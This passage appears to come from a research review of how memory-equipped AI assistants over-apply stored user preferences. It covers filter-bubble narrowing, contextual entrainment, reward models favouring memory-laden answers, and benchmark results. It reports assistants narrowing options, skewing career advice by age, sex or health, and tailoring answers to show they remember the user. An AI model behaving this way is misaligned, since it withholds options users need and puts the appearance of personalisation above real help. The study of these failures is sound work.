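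The opposite worry is that assistants give everyone the same answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns about personal filter bubbles, but it also cites evidence that prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Turning memory off would stop a filter-bubble error but not this sameness, so the answer without memory is an imperfect standard. An assistant that suggests Marina Bay and Chinatown to every visitor to Singapore isn't necessarily offering a wide choice, even though it ignores each visitor's preferences.

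*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants with memory, divides over-personalisation into irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition, with no separate category for narrowed options. The closest is repetition, which means giving nearly identical replies to different questions. The test scores it as one minus the average cosine similarity between replies. An assistant that brought up climbing in answer to questions about weekends, holidays and birthday presents would probably score badly. But the score compares replies with one another, so it can't detect a filter-bubble error within a single reply, such as leaving out museums.

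### Gifts, careers, technical help and research

The error is especially likely to matter with gifts, because the person asking is usually not the person who will use the present. For the user with the moody cat, the stored preference for lively reunions pushed the Valentine's Day suggestions towards a party theme. For a case with a human recipient, suppose a keen cyclist asks for a retirement present for a colleague and the assistant suggests lights, gloves, a repair kit and a cycling memoir. These are all decent presents for the cyclist but may not suit the colleague.

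Narrowing has more serious consequences in careers advice. Wang and colleagues asked about common kinds of side income for simulated users with different profiles. Users aged 22 or under mostly got online surveys, small online tasks and virtual assistant work, while professional options tended to drop out. Suggestions for women leaned towards selling crafts and freelance photography, and those for users in poor physical health left out better-paid work such as consulting.

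These results don't strictly fit the definition, because age, sex and health are not preferences, and nobody in the test had said they liked online surveys. But the loss is of the same kind and probably harder to notice. A climber who gets five climbing suggestions can guess the reason, while a young woman who has never considered consulting has no cue that the assistant would have suggested it to another user.

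Users have reported cases in technical help. A writer for the technology site Make Tech Easier asked Gemini to rank the best versions of Linux for gaming. Gemini's first choice was Pop!_OS, which the writer already used. With personalisation off, Gemini answered the same prompt by ranking Nobara Project first and Pop!_OS fifth. The writer describes only one run with each setting, and a model's answers vary between runs, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It also shows a change in order rather than a loss of options, although the order would have decided the answer if the writer had asked for a single recommendation.

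The same writer's other complaints show how many different things users mean when they say memory made an answer worse. When the writer asked about RCS, a text-messaging standard, on an Android phone with two SIM cards, Gemini gave instructions for an Android app on Linux. The instructions were wrong, and Gemini had focused on the writer's computer when the question was about a phone, which is close to a pure filter-bubble error. An answer about Windows Defender included an unrequested section on Linux, which is redundant information. When the writer described a blue screen after a driver update, a well-known Windows fault, ChatGPT asked for more details because it had Linux on record.

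Other published complaints are harder to classify. Taylor (2026), in *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT’s Memory*, reports advice on barbecue ribs that ChatGPT had tailored to his postcode in Hoboken, New Jersey. A quotation from Kanye West in his custom instructions also led it to try to make a basic website feature "as dope as possible". Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, was planning a piece of fiction when Gemini brought up an imaginary country from an older, unrelated project. On another occasion an assistant treated a stock he had only pretended to buy as a real holding. The country was irrelevant material and the stock was a mistake about the user, and neither shows that the assistant left out useful options. People who write such articles tend to pick their oddest experiences, so the reports show that these things happen but are weak evidence of how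 often.

The error may be hardest to spot in a literature search. Suppose a doctoral student has told her assistant that she prefers interview studies, and asks what research says about whether smaller classes help pupils. The assistant summarises six interview studies with teachers, all real and relevant, but omits Tennessee's STAR experiment of the 1980s, which randomly assigned pupils to smaller or regular classes and which nearly any review of the subject would discuss. The student is asking because she doesn't know the literature, so she can't tell that the best-known experiment is missing.

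### What developers have acknowledged

Google has been the most explicit about filter-bubble errors. Besides the Australian itinerary full of coffee shops, Venkatachary gives the example of a user with a marathon coming up who asks what socks to buy. Gemini could interpret this as a request for running socks only. The error would be excluding other socks, since running socks would be a welcome part of the answer. He also warns that an email about the user's job as a software engineer could lead Gemini to keep anchoring its responses on that job.

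In its launch post for Personal Intelligence, Google describes "over-personalization" slightly differently, as the model connecting unrelated topics, and asks users to give such responses a thumbs down. That definition fits the stylish dog bowls better than the socks, because socks and a marathon are related. Users who follow it may report odd remarks but not narrow lists, particularly when the lists look helpful.

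OpenAI has been less direct. It concedes that saved memories eventually become "incorrect or irrelevant", but this concerns outdated notes more than valid preferences that take over an answer. More suggestive evidence comes from *Memory don't work*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum where a user posted what appeared to be ChatGPT's hidden introduction to the user profile. The text, which OpenAI has not confirmed, describes the profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests" and instructs the model to judge quietly how closely each request is related to it. Unless the two are directly related, the model should not acknowledge the profile at all.

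If the text is genuine, someone at OpenAI noticed the problem and tried to correct it with an instruction. But the instruction is mostly about what the model acknowledges about the user. A model could follow it by never mentioning the user's interest in bouldering, yet still recommend two climbing gyms and a crag because of that interest.

### When narrowing is right

Sometimes the user would reject everything the assistant leaves out. Suppose a user with coeliac disease asks where to have dinner near her hotel in Lyon, and every restaurant in the reply can cook safely without gluten. As in the protein example, all the options fit something the assistant has on record. But the restaurants it left out could make her ill, so she has lost nothing she could use, and a more varied list would be a worse answer.

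Users may also want help cutting down a long list. Google advertises Personal Intelligence under the heading "Narrow your options" and says Gemini can research a big purchase and set out the choices that fit the user. Someone who has already looked at forty dishwashers and asks which three would suit her kitchen wants the answer to depend mainly on her preferences. Wang and colleagues similarly say that less variety may be an advantage in highly personalised recommendations but a drawback when someone wants to explore.

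Even a strict diet should narrow an answer only as far as the diet requires. If the assistant lists only specialist gluten-free bakeries for the user in Lyon, it leaves out several ordinary restaurants nearby that could cook for her safely. If she asks what to see in the city the next morning, her diet is no reason to leave out the Roman theatre.

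## Why a weakly relevant preference takes over

A user's diet can make a sightseeing answer leave out the Roman theatre only if the system gives the model the note about the diet and the model then uses it. Researchers have measured failures at both steps. The way companies train and test their models may also contribute, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Retrieval returns something even when nothing fits

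The simplest retrieval systems always give the model the same number of best-matching entries, even if none is relevant to the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used this design and supplied nine entries with every question.

Hu and colleagues studied what memory systems fetch when a question has nothing to do with the user's past conversations. In one example, a user who has talked about cooking, food blogs and kitchen tools asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The systems still returned a substantial number of entries for such questions, most with low similarity scores. Hu and colleagues suspect that designers would rather fetch too much than miss something useful.

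A minimum similarity score would remove many of these entries. It would not help with what Hu and colleagues call baiting questions, which sound as if they concern the user's interests but don't. The entries that one system, MemU, fetched for those questions had an average similarity of around 80%, so any cut-off low enough to keep useful memories would probably keep these too.

The underlying problem is that an embedding mostly captures what a text is about. This helps explain why Feng and colleagues got only 36% of the roles right when they sorted preferences by similarity. Their embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was right for 30% of the preferences the assistant should have ignored, 26% of those that should have supported the answer and 52% of those that should have dominated it.

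Selecting preferences by cosine similarity can let through a note about rhythmic music when the user wants to fall asleep. It can also miss a sesame allergy when the user asks what to bake for a school fair, even though the allergy could rule out some recipes. A better embedding model might reduce these errors, but the score would still be a single number that doesn't show whether a preference helps with the request or conflicts with it.

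Better retrieval could not prevent every error, because some systems supply a user profile with every question and don't retrieve anything. Wang and colleagues tested models with a profile, with retrieved conversations, with both and with neither. They scored answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for fewer irrelevant personal references. Adding a profile lowered the score by about 2 points, while adding retrieved conversations lowered it by 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Part of the difference may be because a separate step first decided, from the question alone, whether to search memory. Real systems without that step could do worse. Profiles and retrieved conversations both reduced the number of useful options in the answers, and profiles reduced it more.

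*BenchPreS* removed retrieval and gave the models a user's entire memory, about 152 facts and preferences. All ten models found every preference when asked to list them, but they still used preferences that they should have left out in 38% to 86% of cases.

The layout of the memories matters too. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, gave seven models the same memories either as one unstructured list or grouped by area of life. Their best grouping reduced leakage, meaning the influence of a memory from one area on an answer about another, by 8.8% on average. The gain was modest, but it didn't require changing the models or removing any memories.

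### Words in the context become more likely

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(ℓ_t) / Σ exp(ℓ_s), summed over all tokens s

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a token's score rises simply because the token has already appeared in the text the model was given. They call this *contextual entrainment*. Its size is the change in the logit when the context is added:

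Δ_t = ℓ(t | context) − ℓ(t | no context)

Researchers gave five models simple factual prompts such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with and without a short text in front. That text could be a fact of the same kind ("Japan is in Asia"), an unrelated fact, a false statement or a single random word. In every condition, the token from the added text became a more likely answer. Even putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" more likely.

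These tokens usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. A hundredfold rise from 1 in 100,000 still gives only 1 in 1,000, so entrainment alone will rarely turn a factual answer into nonsense. Recommendations are more susceptible because several options can be reasonable. An assistant could suggest a museum, a market or a climbing gym to someone with a free Saturday, and a small push may be enough to decide between them. Each suggestion then becomes context for the next, so an early bias could build up down the list. This is an extrapolation, since Niu and colleagues measured single answers to factual prompts, not lists of suggestions.

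The same tendency makes context useful. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured continuations such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came first, it switched to "Spanish". The added sentence didn't contain the answer, but it showed what sort of answer the prompt called for. A stored preference can help in the same way when it fits the question, which is one reason not to suppress the effect everywhere.

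Feng and colleagues looked for entrainment in the moody cat example, where a preference for lively reunions had given the Valentine's Day suggestions a party theme. They marked the words in the preference that had nothing to do with the cat, including "atmosphere", "reunion" and "lively", and compared the model's probabilities for these words with and without the preference. Adding the preference raised these probabilities markedly from close to zero.

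This is a single example, and the researchers chose both it and the words to track by hand. The model may have been copying words from its context, as in the mango example, or it may have treated the preference as a request to make the present festive. Either explanation would make "reunion" more likely. One way to tell them apart would be to put the same words in a sentence that isn't about the user, such as a line from a novel, and see whether the party theme still appears.

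Copying words can't fully explain the effect. The note about the parent's high-protein diet mentioned meat, soy products and other high-protein foods. The ingredients that GPT-4.1 chose, such as edamame and shrimp, are mostly examples of those categories rather than words from the note. The preference affected which ideas came up as well as which words. Niu and colleagues also found that meaning matters, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. But their experiments don't show how a general preference comes to shape every item on a list.

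### What attention can show

Hu and colleagues tried to trace the problem inside the model by measuring attention. Modern language models contain many small components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token j a weight α_j, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines what the tokens contribute:

output = Σ α_j · v_j

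Here v_j is the information the head takes from token j. Hu and colleagues compared the weights on retrieved memories with those on the user's question, adjusting for length because memories are usually much longer. Memory tokens still received more than twice as much attention on average as question tokens. At a ratio of two per token, a 1,000-token memory would get a hundred times as much total attention as a 20-token question.

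They conclude that memory acts as a privileged signal and may directly cause over-personalisation. The attention weights are weak evidence for this, because a large weight α_j has little effect if the value vector v_j is small or if later parts of the network discard the head's output. Heavy attention to a memory might also be part of how a model identifies it as irrelevant.

Hu and colleagues ran this analysis on one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and their prompts make the result harder to interpret. In their published example, the user asks for budgeting strategies that anyone can adopt, and the model receives several pages about two women's families, painting, running and hopes of adoption. The memory text ends with an instruction not to violate any of the user's preferences, explicit or implicit, and to explain briefly how the response avoids conflicts. A model that follows this instruction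 has to consult the preferences, whatever the question.

They also report that attention became more balanced when the model first reasoned about whether the memories were relevant. But in their example, that step replaced the memories with the words "no relevant context", so it is not surprising that the model attended more to the question.

Intervening in the model gives stronger evidence. Niu and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the heads responsible for entrainment and switched them off by setting their output to zero. Switching off these heads, between 3% and 10% of the total, greatly reduced the effect, and the model's answers became similar to those it gave with no added text. This shows that the heads help to produce entrainment in that model. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding has been shown only in Llama-3.1-8B.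 It extends the work from single words to whole sentences and reports effects on expressed opinions as well as factual answers. The equivalent test for memory would be to switch off such heads while the model answers the question about Leeds, then check whether the museums and markets return.

### Whether training rewards using a preference

Companies want assistants that act on what users have told them, so they have reason to reward models for following preferences. If they seldom reward a model for leaving a preference out, it may learn to use whatever preferences it has on record. *BenchPreS* suggests this explanation for its results, but it remains a hypothesis because companies publish little about how they train models to use memory.

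There is better evidence that published tests had this bias. Feng and colleagues reviewed four earlier benchmarks of memory and personalisation and found that all four treated preferences only as something the answer must respect. *BenchPreS* came to a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of benchmarks. An assistant could do well on such tests by working every stored preference into every answer. OpenAI's measure of preference adherence has the same weakness.

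Training can make a model better at following preferences. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings favoured reasoning about whether an answer matched or violated the user's persona and preferences. A small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters reached 53.8% on multiple-choice questions and 56.0% on open-ended ones, while GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% and 46.2%. These scores don't measure whether the trained model also began to use preferences where they didn't belong. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a later benchmark in the series, begins to fill this gap with tasks such as general questions that the assistant should answer without bringing in the user's tastes.

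Developers often train assistants to give answers that a reward model scores highly. In the nearest thing to a direct test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score the same pairs of answers that the study's users had compared. With the memories in its input, the model scored the answer written with them higher in 81.1% of comparisons, whereas users preferred that answer in 45%. Without the memories in its input, the model scored the other answer higher more often.

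An assistant trained on such scores would be rewarded for showing that it remembers the user, whether or not this helps the user. But nobody in that study trained an assistant on them, and the reward models used at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic may behave differently. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same preference data, but give one copy additional examples where the best answer leaves out the user's stated preference. It would then compare how often each copy narrows its answers.

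Two findings suggest that training models to follow preferences can't fully explain why a weakly relevant preference takes over. Niu and colleagues found entrainment in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had not been trained to follow instructions or user preferences. Some of the pull therefore exists before such training, though later training could strengthen or weaken it. In *BenchPreS*, Gemini 3 Pro used suitable preferences 89% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 87% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro misused unsuitable ones in 86% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-5.2. Whatever the cause of that difference, a model can follow preferences well without misusing them as often as Gemini 3 Pro did.

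### Do stronger models do worse?

Feng and colleagues report *inverse scaling*, meaning that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. They suggest that these models attend more closely to their context and so give too much weight to what is in it. Their detailed results fit this pattern less neatly. The table shows how often each model was right when it should have ignored the preference. In the multiple-choice test, the model had to identify the preference's role, and in free writing it had to answer the user's question. The reminder was a warning to the model that a preference might not apply.

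| Model | Choice, plain prompt | Choice, reminder | Choice, step by step | Writing, plain prompt | Writing, reminder | Writing, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 6% | 33% | 46% | 38% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 38% | 42% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 28% | 46% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 12% | 28% | 7% | 8% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, is the worst at ignoring preferences in the multiple-choice test with either of the first two prompts, which is the opposite of inverse scaling. But it is easily the best in free writing. Neither result is much evidence about its judgement. In the multiple-choice test with the reminder, it was right on 84% of the support cases but only 24% of the dominate cases, so it seems to have answered "support" most of the time whatever the preference was. In free writing with the plain prompt, it left out preferences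 that mattered as well as ones that didn't, respecting binding preferences in only 60% of cases, compared with 96% to 100% for the other models.

Mistral 7B shows the same pattern in *BenchPreS*. It misused preferences in 38% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested, but it also had the lowest rate of using suitable ones, at 50%. A weak model can have a low misuse rate simply because it makes little use of its memory.

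The four models in the table also come from three developers and differ in size, age and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. The scores mostly move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 questions per role. With that many questions, the gap between 2% and 7% in free writing would be two or three answers.

Comparisons within one family of models are more informative, but larger models do better in some families and worse in others. Wang and colleagues scored models on how well they avoided irrelevant mentions of the user's profile, with 100% as the best possible score. Qwen3 improved from 46.8% at 4 billion parameters to 60.0% at 32 billion, with a small dip at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 improved from 40.1% at 8 billion to 45.5% at 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (26.5% against 12.0%). But GPT-5.4 scored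 lower than GPT-5.4-mini (86.3% against 97.3%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash (10.7% against 79.8%).

To explain the trend in the open models, Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models are bad at connecting the profile with the question and so tend to overlook the profile. But smaller models would then make fewer irrelevant mentions, and the results show that they make more. The explanation would fit GPT-5.4-mini better.

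Hu and colleagues also tested Qwen3 and mostly found that larger models did worse. On questions unrelated to the user's history, with a memory system called Mem0, the score for avoiding irrelevant material fell from 38 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 32 for the 32-billion model and 23 for the 235-billion model. With simple retrieval, the 32-billion model scored slightly higher than the 8-billion one, but the largest again scored lowest. The prompts may explain part of the conflict with Wang and colleagues. Hu and colleagues told the model to play the user's friend and to make its replies personalised and engaging where relevant, and larger models may have followed those instructions better.

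Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, give a reason to expect mixed results. They measured entrainment in two families of models, the larger of which ran from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and fitted the curve

E(N) = a · N^b

where N is the number of parameters and E is the boost to a word from the context. The exponent b was negative for false statements (−0.33) and for facts related to the question (−0.13), so larger models resisted these better. It was positive for unrelated facts (+0.09) and random words (+0.22), so larger models copied these more. A tenfold increase in size cuts the boost from a related fact by about a quarter and raises the boost from an unrelated one by about a quarter.

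A weakly relevant preference falls between the related and the unrelated facts, which might help explain why the tests give conflicting results. Kukreja and colleagues think larger models are better at filtering out information that conflicts with their existing knowledge. But the note about bouldering is true and doesn't contradict the model's knowledge of Leeds, so larger models may not filter it out. The models Kukreja and colleagues tested were also small by current standards and had not been trained as chat assistants. The newest model in any of these size comparisons is GPT-5.4, and the results may not hold for models in use in December 2026.

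### When a model reasons first

When models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they made more proper use of preferences but also more improper use. *BenchPreS* found this both when it compared the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 235B and when it ran another model, K-EXAONE, with its reasoning mode on and off. *BenchPreS* suggests that these models break their input into a set of instructions to carry out, and include stored preferences among them.

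In the table above, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped every model to recognise irrelevant preferences in the multiple-choice test, but in free writing it lowered every score to 0% or 2%. However, the two tests used different instructions. The writing prompt told the model to combine the user's preferences with the situation, analyse those preferences and finish with a "personalized suggestion or answer". A model that followed these instructions would fail nearly every ignore case, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

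*BenchPreS* has cleaner evidence that instructions make the difference. With a prompt to include suitable preferences and leave out unsuitable ones, the reasoning version of Qwen3 misused fewer preferences than the non-reasoning version and applied more of the suitable ones, which reversed the earlier comparison. In one published example, a model had to write to the US immigration service for a user who likes sarcasm and a school-newsletter format. Its reasoning covered the stored preferences one at a time and included the point that a sarcastic newsletter could harm the petition, and the model left both preferences out of the letter.

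## Testing whether assistants can set a preference aside

Most tests of memory from before 2026 gave a model a user's preference and a related question, then checked whether the answer respected the preference. A model got no credit in these tests for setting a preference aside when it was inappropriate, such as by leaving sarcasm out of an immigration letter for a user who prefers a sarcastic tone.

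### What earlier tests missed

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built PrefEval, a typical benchmark with 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question on 20 everyday topics. Each preference comes in three forms (stated outright, implied by the user's choices, or mentioned in passing), which makes 3,000 items. They wrote every question so that a generic answer would be likely to break the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. A generic answer would probably include jazz clubs, so a model that fails to recall the preference is likely to get the item wrong.

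This is a sensible way to catch forgetting, but it means no item has a preference the model should ignore. The model judge checked for answers that unknowingly broke the preference, misremembered it, acknowledged it but broke it anyway, or gave no useful recommendations. An overly narrow answer has none of these faults. If a vegetarian asked what to do in New Orleans and got a list of five vegetarian restaurants, the answer would probably pass, because it respects her diet and makes real recommendations.

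The models in PrefEval mostly used preferences too little. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro respected the user's preferences about restaurants in only 7% of answers. This differs from the later finding that models overuse preferences, perhaps because in PrefEval the unrelated conversation separated the preference from the question. When Zhao and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences, its score rose to 91%. Assistants that supply a user profile with every question also draw the model's attention to preferences, but PrefEval can't show whether the model would then apply them where they aren't relevant.

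### Choosing the right role

RPEval, the benchmark that Feng and colleagues built around the roles of ignore, support and dominate, includes preferences that a model should set aside. Of its 8,255 items, 5,012 are ignore cases, 2,366 support and 877 dominate. The human-checked test set has 953 items, of which 691 are ignore cases, 129 support and 133 dominate. Each preference is either stated plainly or implied by the user over several turns of an invented conversation. Some questions come with three to eight preferences that are all irrelevant, and others with several preferences of which one to three are relevant.

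In the multiple-choice task, the model reads the question and selects the role of each preference. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the preferences were plainly stated and the prompt told the model to decide whether they applied.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Several preferences, each one | Several preferences, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 93% | 73% |
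| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 39% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 49% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 39% | 2% |

The best model recognised that a preference was irrelevant less than half as often as people did. Implying the preference instead of stating it made little difference, with scores between 12% and 48% on cases where the assistant should ignore the preference.

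These scores probably rest on about 50 items per role, not the full 953, because they differ in steps of two points. The overall scores also suggest this. GPT-4.1's overall score for single preferences is 53%, the plain average of its scores for the three roles (28%, 34% and 96%). Ignore cases make up 73% of the full test set, so running all of it would have given an overall score of about 38%. A chart of the test tasks also shows groups of 150 items, or 50 for each role. With so few items, GPT-4.1's 28% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the test can't reliably separate it from DeepSeek-V3's 38%. The gap between models and people is much too large to be sampling error.

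The comparison behind that gap isn't entirely fair. The people worked from a guideline that explained the tests for each role with examples, while the models got only a one-sentence definition of each role. The test set also leaves out items where an annotator refused to accept the official label, which favours the people. I would be surprised if these differences explained a gap of almost 50 points, but giving both the same guideline would be an easy way to check.

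Feng and colleagues conclude that several preferences at once make the task much harder, since no model got more than 6% of these questions entirely right. But most of that drop would occur even if each preference were no harder to judge, because an answer counts as right only if every judgment is right. If a person or model judges each preference correctly with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of getting all n right is pⁿ. For five preferences, a p of 0.93 for people gives 70%, close to their actual 73%, and a p of 0.49 for GPT-4.1 gives 3%, close to its actual 6%.

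The models were better at dismissing each irrelevant preference when it came with others. On questions where every preference was irrelevant, GPT-4.1 dismissed 52% of them when there were several, compared with 28% when there was only one, and the other three models improved too. Perhaps a preference looks more relevant when it is the only one given with a question than when it is one of eight that can't all matter. But an assistant that wrongly keeps one preference out of eight can still give a narrow answer.

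### Writing an answer

In RPEval's second task, the model answers the user's question in the ordinary way. GPT-4.1 then receives the preference, the question, the answer and the correct role, and judges whether the answer fits that role. It also grades the answer as a whole and each of five types of error, including filter-bubble errors, from 0 (no problem) to 5 (extremely severe).

Two people graded answers under the same instructions, and their agreement with the judge was 0.87 on a scale called quadratic-weighted kappa:

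κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij · O_ij) / (Σ w_ij · E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)²

Here O_ij is how often the judge gave grade i when a person gave grade j, and E_ij is how often that would happen by chance. A disagreement between 3 and 4 counts as 1, and one between 0 and 5 counts as 25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.87 is high.

The three larger models failed nearly all the ignore cases, as the earlier table shows. But with the plain prompt, all four models did well on support cases, at 94% to 100%. The larger models' answers had an average severity of 3.2 to 4.0 on ignore cases and about 1 on support cases. The judge accepted the role in every one of those support answers, so a grade of 1 seems to be normal for a decent answer.

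The plain prompt has the same flaw as the step-by-step one because it told the models that they "need to refer to the user's persona" when answering. The reminder noted that some preferences can be ignored, but it also instructed the models to refer to the persona where appropriate. The results therefore apply to assistants instructed to personalise their answers, and those instructions may or may not resemble the ones in commercial products.

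These scores also don't count filter-bubble errors separately. An ignore case fails if the preference plays any role in the answer, so a complete packing list that includes stylish dog bowls and a list of only protein dishes both fail. Feng and colleagues report from the severity grades that filter-bubble errors and redundant information were both common and that under-personalisation was rare.

A narrow answer could pass as support under the judge's instructions. They define support as attempting the task "while integrating or partially retaining past preferences", which doesn't require any suggestion that falls outside the preference. The list of protein dishes arguably meets that definition, since every dish also contains vegetables. High scores on support cases therefore may not show that models seldom let a mildly relevant preference take over.

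### Jokes in formal letters

*BenchPreS* tests the simpler decision of whether to apply a stored preference to a particular message. Each of its ten invented users has five stored writing preferences: a role to adopt, a format, a tone, markers such as emojis or bold text, and a nickname. For each user, the model writes 39 messages, each with a specified recipient and task, such as explaining a rental history to a tenant-screening company. That gives 1,950 judgements (10 × 39 × 5) of whether a message reflects a preference. Annotators decided beforehand which preferences suited each message. For example, bold text may be fine in a letter to a tax official, but jokes are not.

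Two rates summarise the results:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences used / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences used / all suitable preferences

An average message has 3.3 unsuitable preferences and 1.7 suitable ones, so ten messages have about 33 and 17. GPT-5.2 had a misapplication rate of 40.95% and an appropriate application rate of 87.33%, equivalent to using about 14 of the 33 unsuitable preferences and 15 of the 17 suitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 86.48% and 88.69%, equivalent to using about 29 of the unsuitable preferences and 15 of the suitable ones, so it used both kinds at nearly the same rate.

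Neither rate means much alone, because a model would score 100% on both by using every preference and 0% on both by using none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had misapplication rates of 53% and 61%, and both used about 88% of suitable preferences. These four models were thus almost equally good at using suitable preferences but differed widely in how well they left out unsuitable ones. Every model could list all the preferences when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the results.

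All the models had trouble leaving out emojis and nicknames. For example, one message to a property insurance agent began "It's Rambo here!" GPT-5.2 was better at dropping unsuitable roles and formats.

*BenchPreS* also had a model grade how well each message achieved its purpose, from 1 to 5, with and without the preferences in memory. Adding the preferences lowered Gemini 3 Pro's average from 4.86 to 3.75. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 4.73 both times, even though it used most of the unsuitable preferences, so a developer who checked only this score would have missed the problem.

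This test measures tone and style in formal letters, not preference narrowing. A letter full of jokes can still contain every fact the recipient needs. Both problems involve applying a preference where it doesn't belong, but formal letters offer much clearer cues, so a model could learn to leave jokes out of letters to tax officials and still recommend climbing gyms to every user who climbs.

### How much the test matters

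*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions where memories from one area of life should not affect an answer about another. The median failure rate was 53%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking failed 91% of the questions, while GPT-5.2 failed only 4%, compared with its 41% misapplication rate in *BenchPreS*. The two tests may have used different settings, but a tenfold difference for the same model suggests that such rates depend as much on the test as on the model.

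The median is also higher than the rate of bad answers. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find questions that provoked failures, and counted a question as failed if any of its three answers was bad. If every question were equally likely to produce a bad answer, a 53% failure rate would mean that 22% of answers were bad. If some questions almost always produced bad answers and others almost never did, the share of bad answers would be closer to 53%.

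Another 100 questions did require memory, which helps identify models that score well on the first set by making little use of memory. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the first set but 53% of the second. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, failing 18% and 2%.

Hu and colleagues compared models with and without memory on the 1,700 items of OP-Bench. Adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26% and 61%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly bring up irrelevant details about them. GPT-4o-mini without memory scored over 99% on the part of the test that checks for such details. Just over half of the items concern repetition. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old by the standards of December 2026.

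### Newer models choose better than they write

Most recently, Lu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on PairPref, which pairs a situation that calls for the user's preference with one that does not. The models first chose among four replies: one that followed the preference, one that departed from it and said so, one that departed from it silently, and one on an unrelated subject. They then wrote their own answers to the same requests. A model passed a pair only if it handled both situations properly.

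| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

The models could often recognise a suitable reply but seldom wrote one for both situations. Even on the pairs where Claude Opus 5 had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers 89% of the time. The stored memories caused most of this use of the preference. In situations where the six models in this comparison should have set the preference aside, their average scores for using it ranged from 65 to 84 out of 100. When the researchers removed the memories, those averages fell to between 8 and 16.

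Some of the failures are debatable. In one case, a user who refuses any coffee that isn't single-origin and poured by hand asks what to order at a market stall. The only coffee that the credit on the user's wristband covers is from the self-serve urn. When choosing among the four replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the one recommending ordinary drip coffee. In its own answer, it wrote "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on food and getting coffee elsewhere. The judge marked this as a failure, but someone who refuses to drink other coffee might be grateful for the advice.

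The scoring also does not account for supporting preferences. Lu and colleagues excluded pairs where an answer offered both a preference-based option and a general one without choosing between them, although a supporting preference often calls for such an answer. Between 6% and 18% of pairs, depending on the model, were excluded either for this reason or because the output was invalid.

The multiple-choice scores may also be too high because models could partly guess the answer from the situations and replies alone. With the memories removed, five models still chose the reply that followed the preference in 30% to 40% of the situations where that reply was suitable, but in only 2% to 3% of those where it wasn't. Such guessing may exaggerate the gap between choosing a reply and writing one, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

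The quality of the situations is also a concern. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs, but the researchers had first rewritten situations in 107 of them, and the models were tested on the original versions. No person checked the judge's grades for the written answers either.

### Invented users and model judges

The users in RPEval, BenchPreS, PersistBench and PairPref are invented, which lets researchers control what the assistant knows and how often an irrelevant preference turns up. About two-thirds of the preferences in BenchPreS are unsuitable for the message, and in about 73% of RPEval's test items the assistant should ignore the preference. Nobody has shown that real conversations have a similar mix, so a misapplication rate of 41% doesn't mean that 41% of a user's answers will go wrong.

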